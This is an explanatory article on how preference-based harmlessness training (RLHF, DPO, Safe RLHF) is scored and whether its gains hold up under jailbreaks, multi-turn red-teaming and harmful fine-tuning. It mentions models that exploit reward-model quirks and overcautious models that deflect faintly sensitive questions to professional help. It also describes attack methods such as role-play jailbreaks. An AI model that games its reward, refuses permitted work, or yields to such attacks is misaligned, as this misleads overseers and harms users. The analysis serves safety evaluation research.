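# Whether harmlessness gains from safety-constrained preference training survive adversarial evaluation

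## How harmlessness is trained with preferences and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text from a very large sample of human writing. That sample includes much that an assistant shouldn't repeat, and after this stage the model will often answer a question about how to commit burglary as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further. In safety-constrained preference training, they collect comparisons between answers, use them to make the model more helpful, and treat harmlessness either as a constraint the model must satisfy or as a separate objective.

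After training, researchers report a harmlessness score, most often from a fixed list of prompts. This score measures how the model behaves on that list, but not how it behaves when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, for example by rewording a request or training the model further.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Choosing between two answers is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), so comparisons are easier to collect than written answers.

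To turn choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

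If a prompt asks how to break into a car, a refusal might score 2.0 for harmlessness and a set of instructions 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that about 82 in 100 annotators will pick the refusal. Scores of −8.0 and −9.5 would give the same prediction. Comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores, so they cannot show whether the better of two answers is good.

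A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, the score *r*. Developers train it to make the annotators' recorded choices probable by minimising −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) over all pairs. In the car example, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the refusal and 1.70 if the annotator chose the instructions, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

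Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers, then fit the reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange answers for which the reward model's scores mean little.

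A single reward must represent both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates them. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores each answer's harm, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. Training keeps the average cost below a limit.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

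$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where *Z* is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. What is left contains nothing but the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers, and developers can minimise it directly over the pairs, with *y_w* as the preferred answer and *y_l* as the rejected one:

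$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *s*(*y*) measures how much more probable answer *y* is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and steadier to train than RLHF.

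For safety, it matters that RLHF draws fresh answers from the model throughout training, while DPO in its basic form trains on a stored set. Rafailov and colleagues would ideally sample that set from the reference model. When a public dataset came from another model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

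### Three families of preference data

Much of the work on harmlessness uses three datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("HH" for helpful and harmless) comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). A group at Peking University produced the other two, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

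| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | Alpaca-7B, a small open model | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| What annotators saw | Two answers at each turn of a live conversation | One question with its answer, then several answers to rank | One question with its answer, then two answers to compare |
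| What they judged | The more helpful answer or, in red-team conversations, the more harmful one | Safe or unsafe across 14 harm categories; separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness | Safe or unsafe across 19 harm categories, with three levels of severity; separate and combined preferences |
| Size | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs on 16,851 prompts; 361,903 comparisons for each quality | 265,000 question-answer pairs on 44,600 prompts; 166,800 comparisons |

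For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers red-teamed a model, meaning they talked to it and tried to draw out harmful replies. At each turn they picked the worse of two answers and continued from there. Bai and colleagues didn't define harm and relied on the crowdworkers' intuitions. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Picking the worse answer made the attacks thorough, but it also made the conversations worse as they went on, so the data contain few examples of a good reply to a hostile user beyond the first turn. Bai and colleagues advise others to collect the better answer instead.

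Of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 came from conversations with the project's first model, before any preference training. The later models, which the team retrained roughly every week, contributed 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team data. The harmlessness comparisons therefore mostly record attacks on a model without preference training, and contain almost nothing about how people would have attacked a trained one.

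For BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues took more than 28,000 prompts, largely from those Anthropic red-team conversations, and kept only the opening question of each, which left prompts of about 14 words on average. Alpaca-7B then answered each question several times at a high sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied. The smaller of the two releases has 30,207 question-answer pairs. Descriptions of the larger usually give its size as 333,963, which is the number of annotations. Each distinct pair received 3.34 annotations on average. About 55% of the labels in the larger release are "unsafe".

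Annotators checked each pair against 14 categories: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination, stereotypes and injustice; violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement; financial crime, property crime and theft; privacy violation; drug abuse, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexually explicit content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. They labelled a pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. The categories overlap and differ greatly in severity. Under the annotation guidelines, both a strongly partisan opinion about a politician's supporters and instructions for a bombing are unsafe.

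BeaverTails annotators judged each question and answer together, asking whether the answer removes the risk that the question carries. Ordinary moderation tools rate each piece of text by itself, so they would flag a vicious question whatever the answer. Under the BeaverTails rule, a plain refusal after a request for criminal advice makes the pair safe, while an innocent sentence like "I agree!" makes the pair unsafe if it follows a bigoted remark. The guidelines tell annotators to rank an answer with reasons, legal facts or guidance above a bare refusal, but both count equally as safe in the safe-or-unsafe label. A model that refused every harmful question would therefore have all of those answers labelled safe.

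Annotators found it much easier to label an answer safe or unsafe than to rank two answers by harmlessness. They agreed with each other on the label 81.68% of the time, but on the ranking only 60.91% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Since DPO and reward models learn from the rankings, much of their training signal is noise.

PKU-SafeRLHF keeps the joint labelling but changes the prompts, the annotation process and the harm categories. A 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model wrote 63.6% of the prompts, and a model without safety training wrote another 14.0%. Human annotators worked with an AI system. The 19 categories add cybercrime, human trafficking, threats to national security and environmental damage, among others, but have no heading for controversial politics or misinformation. The shares of safe answers under the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

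### Four kinds of harmlessness score

The most direct score is the share of a model's answers to a list of harmful prompts that a judge labels safe. The judge may be a person, a classifier, a keyword rule or another language model. Ji and colleagues ran such a test for BeaverTails on four models, using 140 red-team prompts, ten for each category. The result is easy to understand, but 140 prompts is a small sample. A model that gave no unsafe answers could still have a true failure rate of about 2% on prompts of the same kind (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With ten prompts per category, a single answer changes a category's result by ten percentage points. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a lapse in tone counts as much as a bomb recipe.

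Bai and colleagues remark that a model can probably score very well on red-team prompts by replying with something like "I can't answer that." Such a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Earlier in their project, they had trained models that responded to any faintly sensitive question by recommending professional help. Researchers now test for this excessive caution with benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench, both of which *Suan* (2026), a paper on DPO safety training, cites alongside BeaverTails. If a model has learned to recognise harmful requests mainly by their usual wording, a high score on requests worded that way will not reveal this lack of robustness.

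Mean cost replaces the judge's yes or no with the cost model's score, averaged over all answers. The mean can be well below zero, which counts as safe, even when some answers are harmful. If 95 answers have a cost of −5 and five have a cost of +10, the mean is −4.25, but one answer in twenty is harmful. Safe RLHF also constrains the average cost, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy that constraint.

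Mean cost can also be circular, because the same cost model, or one fitted to the same data, may have guided the training. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used the cost model released with BeaverTails both to relabel its training pairs and to score the models trained on them. The paper openly presents this as a synthetic experiment, and the reuse is reasonable there because the aim was to test whether a method can fit a known target. The scores would be weak evidence that people would find the answers harmless.

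Bai and colleagues measured how large this kind of error can grow. They split their comparisons in half, fitted one preference model to each half, trained a language model against one of these models, and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other because the language model had begun to exploit its quirks.

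In the PKU-SafeRLHF work, Ji and colleagues compared cost scores with human safety grades for answers from a range of models, some of them unlike those in the training data. The scores and grades tracked each other well, and a cost of zero fell about where people drew the line between safe and unsafe. This supports using a cost model on ordinary answers, but it is weaker support for using one after training has pushed a model's answers towards those the cost model scores as safe.

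A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model that Ji, Liu and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF beat the original Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in 82.57% of comparisons. This indicates which model is better and roughly how reliably, but it does not measure how many of the winning answers were safe. As in the car example, an answer can win by being the less harmful of two harmful ones. The win rate also depends on the opponent, and Alpaca-7B is easy to beat because it had no safety training.

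Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, put several models on one scale by fitting a number to each from all the pairwise win rates. If one model leads another by Δ points, its expected win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so the gap of 1.5 between the refusal and the instructions would be a lead of about 261 Elo points, which gives the same 82%. Elo has all the limits of the win rate, and it also has no fixed zero, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other models in the same pool, on the same prompts, with the same judge. A gain of 200 points means a win rate of about 76% over the starting model, however harmful that model was.

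### Fixed tests and active opponents

All four scores usually come from static evaluation, which uses the same prompts for every model. In adversarial evaluation, a person or program searches for inputs, conversations or changes to the weights that make the particular model under test fail.

A static evaluation can look adversarial because of where its prompts came from. People wrote the questions behind BeaverTails to trip up Anthropic's models in 2022, and Ji and colleagues describe them as a rigorous test because they were written as attacks. But putting the same questions to a new model is a static evaluation on old attacks, and if its developers trained it on prompts from the same source, the model has already seen similar ones. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues continued the practice in *CourtGuard* (2026), drawing 180 examples each from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as a fixed test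 set for safety classifiers, which got between 18% and 80% of the BeaverTails sample right.

An attacker's options depend mostly on their access to the model. The least demanding kind of access is the ability to send single prompts. The attacker writes or computes one message, called a jailbreak, meant to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A transfer attack reuses a message prepared on another model, while an adaptive attack adjusts the message to the target model or defence. Some attackers use a model's weights to compute the message, but they still send the target only one prompt and do not modify the target itself.

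Holding a conversation helps an attacker because each reply provides information and becomes part of the context for the next request. Much of the training described above does not prepare a model for multi-turn attacks. BeaverTails kept only opening questions, and Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations among the limits of Safe RLHF. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same gap theoretically, noting that people may interact with a model indefinitely, while earlier methods assume exchanges of fixed length. HH-RLHF does contain whole conversations, but they mostly show how things go wrong.

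An attacker who can train a model's weights does not need to find a prompt that gets past its safety training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models through a paid service. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that includes harmful answers. The safety datasets contain labeled examples of such answers, and Dai and colleagues warn that a bad actor could use the data they released to fine-tune a model "with reversed objectives".

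For all of these, the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as answered harmfully. ASR can be measured with or without an attack, so a report has to state which. Without an attack, it equals 100% minus the share of safe answers, provided the prompts and judge are the same. Expert annotators confirmed an ASR of 100% on a set of 50 test answers that Suleymanov and colleagues built with an adaptive attack.

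With ASR in hand, the question about surviving gains becomes one that an experiment can answer. Measure the ASR of the model before safety training and after it, first without an attack and then under a given attacker, keeping the requests, the judge and the attacker's budget the same. The gap between before and after is the gain. The share that survives is the gap under attack divided by the gap without one:

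$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}^{\text{attack}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}^{\text{attack}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}^{\text{no attack}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}^{\text{no attack}}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that safety training cuts ASR from 50% to 5% when nobody attacks, a gain of 45 points. If an attack raises ASR to 95% without the training and 90% with it, 5 of the 45 points remain, or one ninth. If it raises ASR to 95% without the training and 50% with it, the whole gain survives, but the trained model still complies with half of all harmful requests. The share remaining measures what the training contributed, so a developer could be satisfied with it and still be alarmed by the ASR after training, which measures how safe the model is.

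The measured gain in harmlessness depends on which "before" model is used. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic models trained on helpfulness data alone and others trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the harmlessness data fairly well. A comparison between a Safe RLHF model and Alpaca-7B also includes the effects of helpfulness training and every other change between them. For harmful fine-tuning, a fair comparison trains both models on the same data for the same number of steps. The number of steps the attacker needs is also useful to know.

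If researchers attacked only the model that had finished safety training, we can't calculate the share of the harmlessness gain that survives, but the ASR still limits how large the surviving gain can be. The model's ASR before safety training could not have exceeded 100%, so if its ASR under attack is 90% after training, the training lowered the ASR under that attack by at most 10 percentage points.

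## Human red-teaming of models trained on the HH preference data

Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack models with and without harmlessness training under the same conditions. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the resulting 38,961 attacks. A similar earlier dataset held about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models. The team knew of no other public dataset of attacks on a model trained with RLHF to be safe.

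### Four ways to build the assistant

The crowdworkers red-teamed four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The plain model was an ordinary language model with one sample conversation in its prompt to make it reply like an assistant. It had no safety measure and served as the control. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, chosen to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

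The other two types used a preference model, also called a reward model in RLHF. Its training data came from attacks on the largest prompted model, in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two replies, and from separate comparisons of helpfulness. In rejection sampling, the prompted model writes 16 replies to each message, the preference model ranks them, and the attacker sees only the two least harmful. The prompted model's weights do not change. The RLHF model also starts from the prompted model, but training against the preference model changes its weights. Ganguli and colleagues expected the two to behave similarly. Rejection sampling takes more compute to run, while RLHF takes more compute to train.

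Comparing the prompted model with the RLHF model best shows what preference training adds, since the prompted model is the starting point for the RLHF model. This comparison measures the combined effect of helpfulness and harmlessness training.

### What the attackers did and how the team scored it

A crowdworker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked to a model without knowing its type. The instructions asked for four turns, though many conversations were shorter and a few ran longer. As in the rest of the HH red-teaming, the crowdworker chose the worse of two replies at each turn, and so had two chances per turn to get a bad reply. At the end, crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. One paid task consisted of five such conversations, usually on different topics.

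The team also used the preference model to score each of the assistant's replies in context. They took the lowest score in each conversation, since an attacker may need only one harmful reply, but averaging the scores gave similar results.

Across all twelve models, attackers reported success in about 35% of their attempts. This rate mostly reflects attacks on models without RLHF, since only about a fifth of the attacks went to RLHF models of any size. About 46% went to the largest prompted model, because the team needed those attacks to train the preference model.

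Raters often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers reread and rated each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. Fleiss's kappa is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. With the original attacker included, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and all others as failure, and to 0.55 for the reviewers alone. With agreement this low, the ratings can reveal a large difference between two models but could easily miss a modest one.

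### What changed with size

| Model type | Attacks at 2.7B, 13B and 52B | Attackers' own ratings | Preference model's score for the worst reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | No clear trend with size | Flat |
| Prompted | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | No clear trend; no discernible difference from plain | Flat; somewhat more harmful than plain at 52B |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | No clear trend; attacks succeeded least | Flat; hardest to attack overall |
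| RLHF | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | No clear trend | Less harmful as size grows; level with rejection sampling at 52B |

The study's best-known result is that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow. This result rests entirely on the preference model's scores in the last column. Attackers didn't report less success against larger RLHF models, and the same preference model had supplied the reward in training. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they had explicitly trained the RLHF models to maximise harmlessness, so good scores are partly a result of training on the measure itself. Rejection sampling has the same problem because it picks replies by that score.

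The trend may still be real. Conversations that attackers rated as successes generally had lower preference scores, though the match was imperfect. An attacker who has struggled against a resistant model may also give a 4 to a lapse that would have earned a 2 elsewhere, which would flatten the human ratings. But the study can't separate these explanations, so the evidence that harmlessness training works better in larger models is weaker than the clean curve suggests.

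About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some attackers were much more skilled than others. Both could have distorted the comparison, but the main results held when the team adjusted for them.

The prompted model provides the study's clearest contrast between static and adversarial evaluation. Anthropic had earlier found that the same kind of prompt reduced toxic output, especially at 52 billion parameters. Part of that evidence came from RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed set of text openings that a model must continue. The prompt made no discernible difference against live attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed openings were less adversarial than the conversations. The two tests measured different things, so the comparison does not establish that none of the gain survived. The safety measure was also a prompt and involved no preference training.

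For RLHF, the share of the harmlessness gain that survives attack can't be calculated, because the study scored the models in conversations with people trying to cause harm but has no matching score for harmful requests without an attacker. The study does show that preference training lowered the average harmfulness of replies under attack, though many replies were still harmful. In one published example, an RLHF model went along with the attacker for several turns, making up information, before it refused.

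### Why rejection sampling looked safest

Ganguli and colleagues believe that rejection sampling did so well because its replies tended to be evasive. Choosing from 16 candidates can make the replies shown mostly evasive even when the underlying model is only occasionally evasive. Suppose one in five of the prompted model's replies to a hostile question is evasive, and the preference model ranks evasive replies above all others. There is then about an 86% chance that a batch of 16 contains at least two evasive replies, in which case both replies shown to the attacker are evasive.

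The RLHF model has no such filter, so it has to learn not to generate harmful replies. At 52 billion parameters it had caught up with rejection sampling on the preference model's score, though rejection sampling still did better in the attackers' ratings.

The attackers' task did not penalise evasive answers, so interpreting the low attack success against rejection sampling also requires a test on harmless requests. Even rejection sampling sometimes failed. In another published conversation, a rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question at first and began to hesitate only as the requests grew worse.

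### What the attacks leave out

The attackers were crowdworkers whose expertise the team didn't know. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, or at most six minutes per conversation. Paying by the set rewards speed, and some crowdworkers reused a template, such as asking for an insult about one group after another, without thinking much about whether it would work.

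Crowdworkers' lack of expertise also makes some successful attacks hard to interpret. A crowdworker who receives instructions for making a drug or a bomb may be unable to tell whether they are correct. In a cluster of 916 attacks seeking personal information, some of the addresses the models supplied appeared to be invented. An attacker could count incorrect instructions or an invented address as a success, though the practical harm would be much smaller than it looked.

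In the sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded more often than the rest, perhaps because the harm is subtler. No attacker in the whole dataset asked for malicious code, even though the models' training data included Python programs.

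In its own informal testing, the team got offensive output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. This type of attack needs no technical skill, yet it does not appear in the released data, which cover nearly 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers. These crowdworkers' failure to break a model is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

Nobody in the study used a program to search for inputs that elicit harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues mention inputs found this way, which often look like nonsense to people, and treat them as a different kind of attack. The crowdworkers also had less time and training than the experts who later attacked models over many turns.

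Training and testing also matched closely. Crowdworkers attacked the prompted model, the preference model learned from their choices, and crowdworkers with the same kind of task then attacked the RLHF model. The result is good evidence that the effects of training carry over to new conversations with similar attackers, but much weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

### Harmlessness ratings and refreshed data

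Bai and colleagues, who trained the RLHF models in the same project, compared models trained only on helpfulness data with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which Ganguli and colleagues did not do. The helpful-only models were far easier to red-team, while the models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. The scores are Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' preferences, so they don't measure the share of attacks that succeeded.

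The preference models help explain the gap. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness, it did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A preference model that has learned only helpfulness will tend to favour the reply that helps with a burglary. Some of the gain from harmlessness data may therefore come from undoing a problem that helpfulness training creates, and the gain will look larger in a comparison with a helpful-only model than with one that never had preference training.

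Bai and colleagues also tried to keep their data current through what they call iterated online training. About once a week, they collected new comparisons from crowdworkers using the latest RLHF model, then retrained both the preference model and the RLHF model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher. The team then ran another experiment, holding dataset size and training settings fixed, to check that the improvement came from the new data.

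Weekly retraining partly answers the complaint that harmlessness training relies on a fixed list, because a model retrained on its own recent conversations gets feedback on its current mistakes. But the HH data contains no red-team comparisons from the later models, so the weekly feedback covered how the assistant helped people but not how they would attack it.

### How Anthropic reports the two kinds of test in 2026

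These results are dated, because they concern models of at most 52 billion parameters, and both models and attacks have changed greatly since 2022. Anthropic's recent models also now come with classifiers, separate systems that check exchanges and block some of them, so an attacker often has to get past these as well as the model's training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards for high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users, and Anthropic tests it to see what the model does without those safeguards.

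| Test | Version | Protection besides training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Mythos 5.1 | None of Fable's extra safeguards | Undesirable replies somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Harmful conversations over several turns | Mythos 5.1 | None of Fable's extra safeguards | About as good as Mythos 5, with some differences |
| Both of these on claude.ai | Mythos 5.1 | Safety instructions in the system prompt | Better handling of harmful requests |
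| Search for jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Classifiers | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |

Comparing the small slip on plain requests with the apparent resistance to jailbreaks can't show how much of the harmlessness training survives attack. The plain-request result describes the trained model alone, while the jailbreak result describes the trained model behind classifiers. The two also cover different subjects, since the plain requests range across Anthropic's whole usage policy. The jailbreak finding also isn't a rate. It doesn't show how often less serious attacks succeed, and its strength as evidence depends on how hard the testers looked.

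Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, shows a similar pattern. The share of harmless replies to single requests was slightly below the high rates Anthropic had reported for Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In conversations of several turns, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic again found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and it considers the model's cybersecurity safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

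Classifiers also let a developer respond to an attack without retraining the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". That is good protection against a known technique, but it is little evidence of what an attacker could achieve after adapting to the classifier, and no evidence that the underlying model has become harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same separation of model and safeguards in the November releases, which share one underlying model but have stronger safeguards on the public version.

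Anthropic has what it would need to test models before and after harmlessness training. It had a helpful-only version without safeguards for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it let outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Running the same requests and attacks on versions with and without the training, with the classifiers switched off, would isolate the training's effect.

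In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful aims. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed, which is stricter than asking attackers to grade themselves and makes the comparison between the three models fairer. But outside researchers usually have access only to finished models, and these three had already had safety training, so their attack success rates can set only an upper limit on how much that training helped.

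## Safe RLHF's Beaver models on their own test set and on jailbreak prompts

Outsiders can compare Safe RLHF's models with the model they were before harmlessness training, which is rarely possible with commercial models. That starting model is Alpaca-7B, a small model that anyone can reproduce by training LLaMA-7B on 52,000 public examples of following instructions. Dai and colleagues trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The share of harmful answers on their own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Two years later, a rival group gave a Safe RLHF model 120 jailbreak prompts and counted 98 unsafe answers, or 82%. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and perhaps different models, so the jailbreaks may account for only part of the difference between 2% and 82%.

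### How the cost model learns where harm begins

Safe RLHF uses the BeaverTails labelling scheme, which gives each answer a safety label and ranks answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. An annotator giving only one overall ranking would have to decide which quality matters more. With separate rankings, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

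The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let *y_a* be the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and *y_b* the other one, and let *t* be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model *C* then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_a) - C(y_b)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(t_a\,C(y_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(t_b\,C(y_b)\big)\big]$$

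The first part is the Bradley-Terry ranking loss, which depends only on the difference between two costs. The second part, made up of the label losses, fixes the zero point. Suppose a set of burglary instructions has a cost of 2 and a refusal has a cost of −1. The ranking loss is 0.05 and the two label losses add up to 0.44. If both costs rise by 3, the ranking loss stays at 0.05, but the label losses jump to 2.13 because the refusal now has a positive cost. Dai and colleagues describe the label part as an extra comparison between each answer and an imaginary one exactly on the border of harm.

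Safe RLHF also tested replacing this cost model with a plain safety classifier, which learns from the safety labels and ignores the rankings. Harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. A competing method later used the labels without the rankings.

### From a limit on every answer to a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every answer:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

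Here *R* is the reward model's helpfulness score. A language model gives some probability to an enormous number of answers, and this version requires all of them to cost less than zero. That makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks, as Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, explain, and several later methods make the same substitution as Safe RLHF, which limits only the average:

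$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] \le c$$

After the substitution, the constraint limits only the average cost. If 81 of 100 answers have a cost of −5 and the other 19 have a cost of +20, the average is (−405 + 380) / 100 = −0.25. With the limit *c* at zero, the model satisfies the constraint even though 19% of its answers are unsafe.

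Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero only in the first round and lowered it to −3 for the second and third. With the same two costs, a limit of −3 still allows 8% of answers to be unsafe. If safe answers cost −10 instead of −5, it allows 23%. A model can therefore give more harmful answers and stay within the limit if the cost model scores its refusals even lower.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports a similar result from a related experiment, which combined DPO with a limit of zero on average cost. The version Liu and colleagues judged best had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit, with a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of the answers would be on the unsafe side of zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this version gave more harmful answers than a stricter one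 they also trained, but they chose it because it was more helpful and still met the constraint.

To train under the average limit, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets the price of exceeding the limit. Let *J_R* be the expected reward and *J_C* the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Training alternates between two updates that pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

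One update changes the language model to raise its reward and lower its cost, with λ as the weight on cost. The other raises λ when a running average of the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. In the first round, λ starts at 1, and one update raises it by about 5% if the average cost is 5 above the limit. If the average later falls well below the limit, λ shrinks, so training penalises harm less and gives more weight to helpfulness again.

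Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High weights reduced helpfulness, and low weights reduced harmlessness. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. The comparisons used win rates against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4.

### Three rounds and a partly adversarial test set

In each round, the current model answered a set of prompts, annotators labelled and ranked the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then trained the language model against them. The first round drew its safety prompts mainly from public datasets. Before the second and third rounds, researchers on the team attacked the latest Beaver model and added the prompts that worked.

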